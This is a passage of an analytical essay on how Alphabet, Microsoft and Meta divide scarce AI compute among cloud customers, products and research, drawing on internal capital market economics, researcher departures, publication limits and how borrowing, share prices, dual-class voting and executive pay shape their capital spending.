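On the other hand, AI could make each chip more useful for research. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for the model, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, although some parts of the work were becoming automated. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that six weeks later, the head of DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that AI systems helping to improve their successors had been a major factor in the Gemini 4 models' quality and rapid release.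 The two statements are hard to reconcile fully, though AI could speed up many separate tasks while people still limit the overall pace. If that limit goes away, a company with more chips could do more research without hiring anyone, and falling behind would hurt a company much more than it hurt Meta in 2025.

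## How are computing power and research effort divided inside the company?

A diversified technology company's headquarters has to divide its chips among cloud customers, the company's own products and its researchers. Economists call this process an internal capital market, a term that also covers dividing money and staff. These markets usually have no prices, so a division gets more resources by convincing headquarters that it deserves them.

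Jeremy Stein's *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources* (1997) makes the case for letting headquarters decide how to divide resources. Headquarters controls all of the company's divisions, so it can take money from one and give it to a better one, which Stein called winner-picking. A bank can refuse to lend to a business, but it can't move money from one borrower to another. Suppose the five least profitable chips in one division earn $1 an hour each and would earn $3 each in another. Moving them raises the company's profit by $10 an hour without requiring any new chips.

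Winner-picking works only if headquarters knows which division would use the chips better. Stein thought this was easier when the divisions were in related businesses, because executives could compare them. A cloud contract and a research project are hard to compare, because the contract has a price, while the project will probably fail but might produce an advance as important as the transformer.

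Division managers can also distort the choice. In *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets* (2000), David Scharfstein and Stein assumed that managers can spend their time either running their divisions or strengthening their bargaining position. Managers of weak divisions spend more time on bargaining because they have less good work to neglect. The chief executive then has to give them something to keep them cooperative, and a larger budget is often easiest because shareholders bear most of the cost.

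Raghuram Rajan, Henri Servaes and Luigi Zingales reached a similar result in *The Cost of Diversity* (2000). In their model, a division that does well may have to share its gains with the others, so its manager prefers projects whose gains are easy to keep, even if other projects would earn the company more. Headquarters can reduce this problem by giving more to the weaker divisions, which makes the divisions more alike. Data on diversified American companies from 1980 to 1993 fitted the model. The more a company's divisions differed in size and opportunities, the more its investment went to the divisions with poor prospects.

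In *Firm Boundaries Matter* (2014), Amit Seru studied how conglomerates affect research. He compared companies that diversified buyers had acquired with companies whose mergers had fallen through for unrelated reasons. A simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading, because a company that agrees to a takeover may already be running out of ideas. He measured research by the number of patents and how often later patents cited them.

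The acquired companies later produced fewer and less original patents than the companies that stayed independent. The decline was larger when the buyer moved more money between its divisions. It happened mainly because inventors who stayed became less productive, rather than because others left. The buyers also did more of their research through alliances and joint ventures.

Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and DeepMind went on to produce AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. This is a weak counterexample because AI research in those years needed far fewer chips than it does now and rarely competed with paying customers for them.

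### Who loses when compute runs short

Suppose a company has 100 units of compute. It has promised 55 to cloud customers, its own products use 25, and research gets the other 20. Product use then rises by 20 percent, so the products need 30 units, and no new chips will arrive for several months.

| Rule | Cloud customers | Products | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rise | 55 | 25 | 20 |
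| Research gets what is left | 55 | 30 | 15 |
| Research comes first, and cloud customers wait | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Research comes first, and the company keeps its cloud promises | 55 | 25 | 20 |

If research gets only what is left over, it loses a quarter of its compute to cover the whole increase in product use. With a 40 percent increase, it would lose half. If research has priority, either cloud customers lose 9 percent of their compute or the products run on 25 units, by answering more slowly or using a smaller model. The company could also rent 5 units elsewhere, if they are available.

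Research projects also compete with each other for computing power. Suppose 14 of research's 20 units train the next frontier model and 6 run experiments proposed by individual researchers. If headquarters protects only the training run, the 20 percent rise in product use cuts the experiments from 6 units to 1. The chief executive could then truthfully say that the frontier model comes first, while most researchers complain that they cannot get chips.

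### Alphabet's stated order

On a call in July 2026, an analyst asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, how the company allocates its TPUs, the AI chips it designs. He said the first priority was "what we need to compete at the frontier", according to AllMind's transcript. Search, YouTube and the cloud business came after that. Within the cloud business, Google favoured running its own models for customers over renting out the chips themselves.

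Pichai was more explicit in a podcast interview that October. He said that DeepMind gets priority for compute and that the cloud business was "forgoing short-term revenues" as a result, according to EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026). He did not say how much revenue the cloud business was forgoing or how much compute research receives.

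*谷歌CEO最新访谈*, by 龙, gives the fullest account of Pichai's reasons. He argued that a company at the frontier sees new abilities earlier and can prepare for them, and that better models help researchers build the next ones. He added that some scarcity is good even for researchers, because it pushes them to find more efficient methods.

Epoch AI found weak evidence that DeepMind used the equivalent of about a million H100 chips for research and development at the end of 2025. Long rental contracts in summer 2025 cost about $1.30 an hour per H100, so Google could have rented out a million of them for about $11.4 billion a year. That lost revenue is a rough estimate of the research's opportunity cost. The chips probably cost Google less than $1 an hour each, or under $8.8 billion a year. The gap between their rental value and their cost to Google has probably widened since, because the shortage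 has made compute more valuable.

Part of the cloud business is running Gemini for paying companies, so Ashkenazi's statement that about half of Alphabet's machine-learning compute would go to cloud doesn't necessarily conflict with Pichai's order of priorities. Epoch AI's central estimates for the end of 2025 show how much this matters.

| Share of Google's working AI chips | DeepMind's research and models | Everything else |
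|---|---|---|
| Cloud business | 17.5% | 32.5% |
| Rest of Google | 28.5% | 21.5% |
| Total | 46% | 54% |

DeepMind's researchers cannot use the 17.5 percent for experiments, because those chips are serving customers. The 28.5 percent also includes chips that run Google Search's AI answers and the Gemini app, so research would get less than that. Yet SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, estimated that DeepMind's training alone took roughly 40 percent of Google's compute. Both estimates involve a lot of guesswork, and outsiders cannot tell from them whether research gets as much as Pichai implies.

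### What Google's researchers report

Bloomberg's *Google's own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (May 2026) is the best-sourced account of the competition for chips. It reports that in the summer of 2025 Andrew Dai, then a researcher at DeepMind, photographed a board game and asked Gemini who was winning. Neither Gemini nor rival models could tell. Dai wanted to work on the problem but concluded that he would never get enough compute for it at Google, so he left and founded a start-up, Elorian.

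Other current and former Google employees told Bloomberg that compute goes mainly to high-priority projects such as improving Gemini, and that researchers sometimes feel they lose out to paying customers. Oren Etzioni, a professor emeritus at the University of Washington, said that "every TPU has three suitors". Google replied that it has a rigorous process for balancing current customers' needs against long-term research.

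Dai also described a shortage that did not involve customers. In 2024, Google paused some research projects for about a quarter because of a large training run, and some people abandoned their work. This matches the example in which headquarters protects the training run and cuts the experiments. Pichai's statements and the researchers' complaints can therefore both be true, because his promise covers frontier models and their complaints are often about other work.

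Most of the people Bloomberg names now run start-ups and want to hire researchers, so they have a reason to make Google sound frustrating. But their accounts agree on details that would be odd to invent, and Google did not deny them.

Cloud sales can still leave researchers short of chips. The Next Web's *Google Cloud is booming by selling the AI chips* cites a CNBC report that researchers were frustrated because they could not get chips for ambitious projects while Google sold the same chips to outsiders, including Anthropic. Anthropic announced in *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and services* that its agreement with Google would bring well over a gigawatt of capacity online in 2026. For comparison, OpenAI's total supply at the end of 2025 was about 1.9 gigawatts.

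Meta also has a deal for Google's chips. Selling chips to a rival makes more sense when Google owns part of that rival, and in April Google agreed to invest $10 billion in Anthropic and possibly $30 billion more, according to Axios' *Google's $40B Anthropic move is Big Tech's latest huge AI bet* (2026). If a customer then switches from Gemini to Claude, Google loses that sale but earns rent on the chips and a share of Anthropic's growth.

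DeepMind's first call on compute applies mainly to capacity that nobody has booked, because Google cannot take back chips promised to cloud customers without breaking its contracts. Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) reported $462 billion of unfulfilled cloud orders at the end of March, and the total had risen to $514 billion by the end of June. Pichai said in October that the present supply reflects choices he made in 2024, when Google could only guess how much compute its researchers would need two years later.

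He has tried to ease the conflict. Google planned to rent capacity from other companies in the third quarter until its new data centres were ready. It has also started selling TPUs to customers who install them in their own buildings. These sales help DeepMind if Google is mainly short of buildings and electricity, but if it is short of chips, each TPU it sells is one that its researchers cannot use.

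### Microsoft's remainder

On Microsoft's January 2026 earnings call, Amy Hood, the finance chief, said that new computing capacity went first to meeting the growing use of products such as Copilot, then to research and product development, and that Azure's customers got the remainder. Azure grew 39 percent, and she said its growth would have passed 40 percent if it had received all the AI chips that came into service in the previous two quarters.

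The minimum sacrifice is small. Azure brought in just over $100 billion in the year to June 2026, 41 percent more than in the year before, so it averaged about $18 billion a quarter in the earlier year. Each extra percentage point of growth would have added around $180 million a quarter. But Hood said only that growth would have passed 40 percent, which would also be true if it had reached 45 percent.

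The choice can still be profitable. Suppose an hour on a chip earns $2 from an Azure customer and the equivalent of $4 from a Copilot subscriber. The company should then use the chip for Copilot as long as it has more subscribers to serve. The comparison is harder for the MAI models, because a chip used to train one earns nothing until the model replaces a supplier's model or attracts customers.

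Microsoft (2026) reported in July that its operating expenses rose 10 percent in the quarter to June. Hood attributed the increase partly to more compute for research and development but did not give the amount. Microsoft also said that its own chip, Maia 200, runs both OpenAI's models and MAI's, so it can shift chips between them as demand changes.

Microsoft expects to roughly double its total capacity in two years. That makes capacity easier to divide, because Microsoft can give research more without taking any from Azure. Azure's growth reached 48 percent in the third quarter of 2026, which suggests its customers were getting plenty of the new chips.

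### Meta without cloud customers

Meta has had no cloud business, so it has mainly had to divide its computing power between its recommender systems and its frontier laboratory. The evidence on the split is thin. Epoch AI cites podcast remarks by industry analysts in mid-2025 that recommenders used 50 to 60 percent of Meta's GPUs. It also cites a SemiAnalysis model in which the laboratory received about half of the compute that Meta added in 2025. By late 2024, Meta had built a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips, roughly 15 percent of its compute at the time, for its Llama models.

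Zuckerberg promised Meta Superintelligence Labs "by far the greatest compute per researcher", a measure on which a small team can easily lead. If a laboratory has a million chips and 2,000 researchers, it has 500 chips per researcher. If half of the researchers leave, the figure doubles to 1,000, even though the company has not bought any chips or moved any from its recommendation systems.

Meta may start selling some of its computing capacity, according to Epoch AI, which would give it a market price to compare with the value of its internal uses. Suppose the least useful chip in the recommender system adds $1 an hour to advertising revenue. Moving it to the laboratory costs Meta $1 an hour today. If an outside customer would pay $1.30, the chip would have to be worth at least that much to Meta in either place to justify keeping it. Selling capacity could therefore lead both the laboratory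 and the recommender system to give up chips they had treated as nearly free.

Selling computing power to outside customers would also make the division more rigid. Meta can now move chips between its laboratory and its recommendation systems whenever it likes, but it couldn't take back capacity promised to a customer under a two-year contract, even if either group needed it. Meta would do better to sell short contracts while it is unsure how much computing power its laboratory will need, though customers will pay less for them.

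### From many projects to one model

Google Brain, the company's older AI laboratory, used to divide compute through something close to a market. Dai and another former researcher, Anna Goldie, told Bloomberg that researchers received credits and used them to buy time on chips, at prices that rose and fell with demand. Some people pooled their credits, and some used their teammates' credits while the teammates slept or were on holiday.

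A market like this suits many small experiments, because nobody has to persuade a manager that an odd idea is worth trying, but it is bad at assembling one very large project. Suppose 500 researchers each have credits for 40 chips, and a training run needs 10,000 chips for three months. The run would need as many chips as 250 of them have in total. Few researchers would voluntarily give up their credits for a project that somebody else leads.

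In 2023 Google merged Brain with the more top-down DeepMind to catch up with OpenAI. Google still has a pool of compute for individual researchers, but Dai said it shrinks when the company trains a large model. Researchers who want more compute often choose short-term questions whose answers could go into the next version of Gemini, since that makes it easier to convince their leaders to provide it.

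Tom McGrath, who left in 2023, said that some people worked on language models despite being more interested in other work, because they could expect compute and promotion for it and no chips otherwise. This resembles the lobbying in Scharfstein and Stein's model, except that these researchers change their work as well as their arguments.

Concentrating on one model can be efficient if the company's leaders have chosen the right one. Ioannis Antonoglou, who worked on AlphaGo and later on Gemini, thought Google was giving too little compute to post-training, the later stage in which a model learns from specialised data and practice. He and a colleague believed reinforcement learning would be the next advance, and they left in 2024 to found ReflectionAI. Reinforcement learning became one of the main sources of progress the following year. In a laboratory with many independent budgets, someone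 would probably have funded it earlier.

Product dependence may have caused a similar mistake with programming. For *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, Nolan (2026) spoke to three current DeepMind employees and one former one. One engineer said that in the summer of 2025 Google was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat, and neglected coding while its rivals concentrated on it. Coding ability turned out to matter for ordinary products too, because an agent that can write and run code can also organise files or prepare documents.

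Google had a search business to protect, while Anthropic had none and could put its effort into coding. But one engineer's recollection is weak evidence that protecting search held back Google's coding work, and Google may have misjudged how useful coding agents would be. A Google spokesperson acknowledged that the company needed to improve in coding and said its teams were working on it. According to Dai, coding had become one of the priorities crowding out other research by May 2026.

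DeepMind's organisation has also moved closer to Google's products. In June 2025 Google made DeepMind's chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief AI architect to bring models into products faster, according to an internal memo reported by Reuters. A larger change followed on 5 August 2026, when *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) announced that Demis Hassabis, who had co-founded DeepMind and run it since, was becoming its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist.

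Kavukcuoglu took charge of DeepMind and now reports directly to Pichai. He oversees Gemini model development, frontier research and the Gemini app, according to Business Today (2026). One executive can therefore weigh long-term research against the app's needs without a dispute between divisions. The risk is that the app's problems will always be more urgent than the research.

Three engineers told Nolan that the change moved power from London to Google's headquarters in California and cost DeepMind some of its independence. Google disputed this and said DeepMind would keep its research autonomy. The formal change may also have made less difference than it seemed, because Kavukcuoglu had already been running DeepMind day to day, as Peers points out in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*.

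By November DeepMind had moved further towards a single line of research. According to *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026), it no longer keeps separate teams for specialised projects such as AlphaFold and nuclear fusion, and uses one general-purpose system for both science and products. AI agents also control an undisclosed share of the laboratory's compute and decide which experiments to run for the next Gemini model. Human researchers, who already found it hard to get chips, now compete with the agents for them.

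Meta made similar choices more abruptly. Its older research group, Fundamental AI Research (FAIR), had published its work openly for a decade and had considerable freedom to choose its subjects. In the summer of 2025, Meta placed FAIR inside Meta Superintelligence Labs, alongside a new team, TBD Lab, that would build the frontier models. That October, Meta cut about 600 jobs from Superintelligence Labs, including jobs in FAIR and the product and infrastructure teams, but none from TBD Lab.

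Alexandr Wang told staff that a smaller organisation would need fewer conversations to make a decision. Yann LeCun, who founded FAIR and doubted that language models would lead to human-level intelligence, announced in November that he was leaving to start a company. Meta had good reason to concentrate its efforts after Llama 4 disappointed, but it also lost its most prominent supporter of a different approach.

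Companies outside the United States have had similar tensions. Junyang Lin, who led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, announced in March 2026 that he was stepping down. Press reports linked his departure to a reorganisation and to disagreement over how far the team should serve Alibaba's products. Those reports relied largely on unnamed sources, so the reasons for his departure are much less certain than the departure itself.

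### Limits on publication

A company that depends on its models also has less reason to tell others how it makes them. Google published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built ChatGPT on it. In April 2025 the Financial Times, which interviewed seven current and former research scientists, reported that DeepMind had since made publication harder. Papers on generative AI that DeepMind considered strategic had to wait six months, and researchers had to convince several colleagues that a paper should be published.

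Google's six-month embargo on publishing a method does it little harm if rivals would take longer than that to discover the method themselves, and it protects a lead that might otherwise vanish within weeks. Suppose a technique would save each of three competitors $500 million a year in compute. A six-month delay would deny each of them $250 million in savings, or $750 million in total, which gives Google a strong commercial reason not to publish promptly.

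Secrecy also has disadvantages for Google. Researchers build their reputations through papers, so limits on publication make a job there less attractive. If work is published, outside scientists may also find mistakes or improvements that Google's staff missed. The benefits of publishing are spread over years and many people, while a competitor's gain from a specific paper is easy to imagine, so a review committee will tend to give that gain too much weight.

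One employee told the Financial Times that DeepMind's publication restrictions had stopped a paper showing that Gemini was less capable or less safe than rivals, especially OpenAI's GPT-4. The same person said DeepMind had also blocked a paper about weaknesses in ChatGPT, because publishing it might have looked like retaliation. DeepMind still publishes hundreds of papers a year, but readers who use companies' published research to judge how safe their models are have to allow for comparisons that were never published.

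### Why researchers leave

DeepMind lost several of its best-known people in 2026. In one week in June, Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, went to Anthropic. Jeff Dean, the chief scientist, left in August to start a company, Discovery Loop, with three colleagues. Google said Dean's departure was unrelated to the change in Hassabis's role on the same day, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

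The Next Web connects the departures with the shortage of chips, which was clearly Dai's main reason for leaving. The employees who spoke to Nolan gave several other reasons, including large offers from rivals, frustration at falling behind, and the chance to get rich from shares in a laboratory that had not yet gone public. Some were exhausted by 60-hour weeks. Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety, resigned over Google's agreement to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks.

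More compute would not have solved most of these problems. When Goldie planned to leave, Google offered her more compute to stay. She left anyway and co-founded Ricursive Intelligence, which raised $335 million and obtained about as much compute as Google had offered. There she no longer had to ask "10 layers above me for permission". Google's offer is close to what Scharfstein and Stein predicted, since the company tried to keep a valuable person by giving her a larger budget. If she had accepted, somebody else at Google would have received less compute.

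*Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (Kan, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026) took the August departures as a sign of DeepMind's long-term failure, from which the cloud business would gain in the short term. The prediction of failure looks premature, because Google released Gemini 4 Argon two months later and the model scored unusually well. But Google had begun training Argon before the departures, so its success cannot show how well DeepMind will do without the people who left.

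Seru's study suggests that counting departures may miss the larger effect. In his data, research suffered mainly because the inventors who stayed produced less. The equivalent at Google would be researchers who keep their jobs but drop unusual ideas because they expect to be refused chips. Nobody outside the company can count those ideas, and even Google's executives would find it difficult, since the researchers may never ask for the chips.

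Google's response also resembles the alliances and joint ventures in Seru's study. Google will invest in Dean's company, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, now runs Ineffable Intelligence, a start-up that rents Nvidia chips from Google Cloud, according to Stanciuc's *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (2026). As a customer with a contract, Silver probably has a firmer claim on Google's compute than most of its own researchers.

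## Do shareholders, lenders and pay schemes restrain or drive the spending?

Google can promise its researchers chips because its older products make so much money. For two decades, advertising paid for the company's research and left enough to buy back shares. Managers who spend only what their business earns need nobody's permission. Once they spend more, the company has to use its savings, borrow or sell shares, and lenders and investors get a chance to refuse.

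Free cash flow, the cash a business brings in minus its capital expenditure, shows when a company has reached that point. Alphabet's turned negative for the first time in its history in the second quarter of 2026, and fell further in the third. The table is based on Rijo (2026), *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, and on Alphabet's filings.

| Alphabet, 2026 | Second quarter | Third quarter |
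|---|---|---|
| Operating income | $40.8bn | $40.6bn |
| Cash from operations | $39.1bn | $42.3bn |
| Capital expenditure | $44.9bn | $51.4bn |
| Free cash flow | −$5.9bn | −$9.1bn |

Operating income stayed high because companies deduct the cost of equipment from it gradually, as depreciation. A $6 billion order of servers that last six years takes $6 billion of cash at once but lowers profit by only $1 billion a year. Net profit can be even more misleading. Alphabet reported a net profit of $112 billion in the second quarter, a corporate record, but 69 percent of it came from paper gains on its stakes in SpaceX and Anthropic, according to *AI is forcing Big Tech to do something it’s never done* (Roytburg, 2026).

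Google Services, the division that includes Search and YouTube, had operating income of $39.2 billion in the third quarter, about $12 billion less than Alphabet's capex, so the older products can no longer pay for the construction by themselves. Google Cloud contributed another $11.1 billion in operating income.

Besides capex, Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European fine that quarter and added $3.2 billion to its inventory, largely to prepare for sales of TPU systems. Without those two items, free cash flow would have been about −$0.6 billion. But Alphabet's guidance implies capex of $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter. If operations bring in $42.3 billion again, capex will exceed operating cash flow by $21 billion to $31 billion.

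Meta's free cash flow fell from $10.6 billion to −$2.1 billion in a year. Among Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, only Microsoft still covered its capital expenditure with cash from its business. The four companies' combined free cash flow was $62 billion over the twelve months to September, down from $209 billion a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald.

### Borrowing and selling shares

Alphabet raised money well before it ran short. Its *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2026) shows that in the first half of 2026 it borrowed $51.8 billion and raised $49.5 billion by selling shares, although its free cash flow was still slightly positive, at about $4 billion. The share sales consisted of a public sale ($20.5 billion), preferred shares that later convert into ordinary ones ($19 billion) and a private sale to the investment company Berkshire Hathaway ($10 billion). *Alphabet's Google Cloud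 revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) gives a total of $84.8 billion, probably because it includes much of a $40 billion share programme that Alphabet had not started to use by the end of June.

Alphabet spent some of the money on acquisitions, mainly the security company Wiz. At the end of June it still held $242.5 billion in cash and securities, enough to cover more than six years of quarterly shortfalls as large as the third quarter's. It had stopped buying back shares, and in the third quarter it borrowed another $28.7 billion and sold $12.4 billion of new shares.

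Saran (2026) reports in *Alphabet borrows $100bn to pay for AI investments* that Alphabet's debt grew from $16 billion to $100 billion. Alphabet's filing supports the second figure, showing long-term debt of $98.2 billion at the end of June. Long-term debt was $125.1 billion by September, up from $21.6 billion a year earlier, according to *美股業績丨Alphabet Q3業績遜預期 自由現金流驟降* in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報.

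Lenders have shown little sign of refusing to fund the spending. When Alphabet sold $25 billion of bonds in August, investors offered about $115 billion (Dina, 2026, *Alphabet raises $25bn in bonds to fund its AI build-out*). Alphabet had to pay higher interest than before, but an extra half percentage point on $25 billion costs only $125 million a year.

Alphabet's bondholders also have little reason to ask whether its data centres will be profitable. They are owed the same interest whether Gemini succeeds or fails, so they only need to know whether Alphabet can pay it. In the second quarter, Alphabet's operating income was 32 times its interest bill, so it is far from the point where doubts about repayment would let lenders restrain it.

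### What a fall in the share price means

Shareholders bear the loss if the spending fails, so their reaction should be better evidence of whether it is worthwhile. The table shows share-price moves alongside the results that accompanied them.

| Results | Guidance for 2026 capex | Cloud growth | Share price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, July | Raised to $195–205bn | 82% | Down nearly 7% the next day |
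| Alphabet, October | Unchanged | 103% | Down 12.6% the next day |
| Meta, October | Low end raised by $5bn | No cloud business | Up more than 5% in after-hours trading |

Investors do not seem to have been reacting to capex alone. Meta's shares did not fall, even though it had raised the bottom of its capex guidance range and its free cash flow had just turned negative. Alphabet's October results disappointed investors even though its guidance was unchanged and its cloud revenue had doubled. Amazon also left its guidance unchanged in October, and its results disappointed investors too, according to Fitzgerald.

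Share prices respond to the difference between what a company reports and what investors expected. 信報 lists analysts' forecasts for Alphabet's third quarter.

| Alphabet, third quarter of 2026 | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Search revenue | $64.9bn | $63.4bn |
| Cloud revenue | $29.1bn | $30.7bn |
| Operating income | $43.2bn | $40.6bn |
| Free cash flow | −$2.7bn | −$9.1bn |
| Capital expenditure | $55.1bn | $51.4bn |

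Capex was lower than analysts expected, so it cannot have been a bad surprise in itself. Search, profit and cash were disappointing, and those figures all came out within the same hour. Investors may also have reacted to an $8.7 billion paper loss on Alphabet's shareholdings. In July, worries about powerful new Chinese open-weight models had also unsettled technology shares that week.

Professional investors also disagreed about the cause. David Wagner, a portfolio manager at Aptus Capital Advisors, told clients that Alphabet's cloud business had performed as it should and "the problem is everything else", especially search. The analyst Luke Lango thought investors were punishing Alphabet for paying for AI with "shareholders' money instead of its own cash".

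The size of the fall favours Wagner's explanation. EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026) gives a closing price of $283.82, which implies a drop of about $41 on each of roughly 12.2 billion shares, or $500 billion. Writing off all of Alphabet's 2026 capex as worthless would explain only about $200 billion of that. To explain the rest, investors would also have had to write off all of the $300 billion that analysts expect for 2027, just after cloud revenue had doubled. A fear that AI is damaging search could more easily explain a loss that large.

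Higher capex can also be good news. If a company announces $10 billion of extra spending because customers have signed contracts worth $15 billion after running costs, its shares should rise. If it announces the same increase because it fears a rival, they should fall. Researchers usually deal with this ambiguity by comparing many announcements, but four companies reporting three times produce only twelve, each with half a dozen surprises that could also move the shares.

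### Whether companies respond

Alphabet did not visibly cut back after the July fall. Its capex rose by another $6.4 billion the following quarter, and in October it repeated that spending would increase significantly in 2027. Microsoft did lower its guidance in October, but it did so because suppliers were late.

A lower share price makes raising money more expensive, though not by much for a company as large as Alphabet. To raise $40 billion, Alphabet would have had to sell 123 million shares at the price before the October fall and 141 million at the price after it. The extra 18 million shares are about 0.15 percent of the company.

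Investors had more success with Meta in 2022. That October its shares fell by about a quarter in a day, after it forecast capex of $34 billion to $39 billion for 2023 while its revenue was shrinking. Altimeter Capital, a Meta shareholder, had published a letter the same week asking it to spend less. Meta cut 11,000 jobs in November, and by February it had lowered its capex forecast to between $30 billion and $33 billion.

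Zuckerberg controlled most of the votes and could have ignored the pressure. But Meta pays its engineers partly in stock, so a collapse in the share price cuts their pay and makes them easier to hire away. In 2026, by contrast, revenue is growing quickly, which makes it much harder for critics to argue that the spending is wasteful.

### Jensen's case against spare cash

In *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986), the economist Michael Jensen gave the classic reason to distrust managers with spare cash. By "free cash flow" he meant the cash left after a company has funded every project that returns more than its investors could earn elsewhere at similar risk, which is not how accountants use the term today. Jensen thought managers should pay this cash out to shareholders but would often rather reinvest it, because running a larger company brings power and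 usually higher pay.

His main example was the oil industry. High prices in the 1970s left oil companies with a lot of cash, and they kept exploring even after new oil was worth less than it cost to find. They also bought unrelated businesses, such as the Montgomery Ward department stores, which Mobil acquired.

Suppose a company's operations bring in $100 billion and it has $60 billion of good projects. It spends the other $40 billion on data centres that will earn 4 percent a year indefinitely, when shareholders could earn 10 percent elsewhere. The data centres bring in $1.6 billion a year, which is worth $16 billion at a 10 percent return, so shareholders lose $24 billion. The company's free cash flow, as accountants define it, is zero, but it would also be zero if all $100 billion had gone to good projects. Alphabet's negative free cash flow could therefore reflect either wise investment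 or waste.

Jensen's remedy was for a company to borrow, give the money to shareholders and owe its future cash to lenders, which would leave its managers less to misspend. Alphabet has instead borrowed to give its managers more to invest. But Jensen also observed that managers who rely on internal cash avoid the scrutiny of outside investors. His argument therefore gives more reason to worry about the years when advertising paid for everything than about 2026, when Alphabet has to persuade outsiders to buy its shares and bonds.

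The usual defence of founder control is that outside shareholders are too impatient. When Facebook (now Meta) first planned to issue non-voting shares, Fortune (2016) argued that a founder who controls the votes can resist activist investors, who buy enough of a company to influence its board and then press for quick returns. Facebook dropped the plan in 2017, just before a shareholder lawsuit was due to go to trial.

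Both arguments concern founders such as Zuckerberg, whose share of the votes is much larger than their share of the profits. In *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (2009), Ronald Masulis, Cong Wang and Fei Xie studied American companies with two classes of shares. They found that each dollar of capex added less value for shareholders when the gap between insiders' share of the votes and their share of the profits was wider. That supports Jensen, though few of those companies had a growth record like Meta's.

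### Who can outvote the executives

Meta's Class A shares carry one vote each and its Class B shares carry ten. Zuckerberg owns almost all of the Class B shares, according to ICCR, a group of religious investors that campaigns on corporate conduct. Holders of 1,758 million Class A shares and 342 million Class B shares attended or were represented at the May 2026 annual meeting, according to Meta (2026). The Class B shares made up 16 percent of that total but carried 3,423 million of the 5,181 million votes, or 66 percent. If every Class A holder there had voted to cut AI spending, the Class B holders could still have outvoted them by almost two to one.

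ICCR wants Meta to report votes separately for each class of share. Meanwhile, outsiders can estimate the split. If a proposal received 25 percent of the votes and all the Class B shares opposed it, about 74 percent of the Class A shares present must have supported it. PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* sets out a recurring proposal that asks the board to phase out Class B's extra votes, normally within seven years, but the proposal cannot pass without Zuckerberg's support.

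In October 2026, Meta revived the idea of non-voting shares by announcing a two-for-one split in the form of new Class C shares (Riley, 2026, *Meta beats on revenue and splits its stock with nonvoting shares*). Meta can issue more of these shares to raise money, buy companies or recruit researchers without reducing Zuckerberg's control (Hoffman, 2026, *Meta’s new class of nonvoting stock lets Zuckerberg fund AI*). He holds 60.6 percent of the votes, according to *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions* (Rijo, 2026).

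AI is probably not the whole reason for Meta's plan to issue non-voting Class C shares. Meta could have raised about $700 billion by selling ordinary shares before Zuckerberg lost his voting majority, according to *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California* (Gerut, 2026). That is five years of capex at the 2026 rate. Class C shares would also let Zuckerberg raise money to pay a proposed California wealth tax without selling any votes. Shareholders have sued to block the plan, according to *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan* (Dina, 2026).

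The plan could weaken Zuckerberg's own financial reason to avoid wasteful spending. The attendance figures imply that he owns about 13 percent of Meta, so if the company wasted $100 billion, he would bear about $13 billion of the loss. If he sold all the Class C shares he received in the split, he would halve his stake and bear less than $7 billion, but keep the same number of votes.

Alphabet has a similar structure. In January it had 5,822 million Class A shares with one vote each, 837 million Class B shares with ten, and 5,438 million Class C shares with none, according to Alphabet's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2026). Class B carries 59 percent of the votes with 7 percent of the shares. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own most of the Class B shares. Neither runs Alphabet from day to day, so Pichai, unlike Zuckerberg, has to satisfy shareholders who could remove him.

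Ordinary voting has not visibly restrained spending at Microsoft or Amazon, where each ordinary share has one vote and no single shareholder has a majority. These two should have been more cautious than Alphabet and Meta if founder control were the main cause of the spending, but Amazon has the largest budget of the four. Between January and October, Amazon raised its guidance by 10 percent, compared with about 11 percent at Alphabet and 12 percent at Meta, measured from the middle of each range. Microsoft's rose by about a fifth from Fitzgerald's January estimate. Four companies in different businesses are a weak test of whether founder control drives spending.

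### What executive pay rewards

Boards can also influence spending through the pay of the people who decide on it. Zuckerberg has taken a salary of $1 for more than a decade, with no bonus and no new shares, so his financial incentive comes from the shares he already owns. When Andy Jassy became Amazon's chief executive in 2021, the company awarded him shares then worth more than $200 million, which he receives over ten years without having to meet any target.

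Alphabet tied more of its pay to results. About 60 percent of Pichai's 2022 award consisted of shares whose number depended on how well Alphabet's shareholders did compared with those of other large American companies. Such an award can make risk attractive. In an invented example, an executive receives no shares if the company does badly, a target number if it matches its peers, and twice the target if it does well. The executive is considering a gamble that has an even chance of raising or lowering the share price by 20 percent.

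| Outcome | Share price | Shares received | Value of the award |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gamble | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Gamble succeeds | 120 | 2 | 240 |
| Gamble fails | 80 | 0 | 0 |

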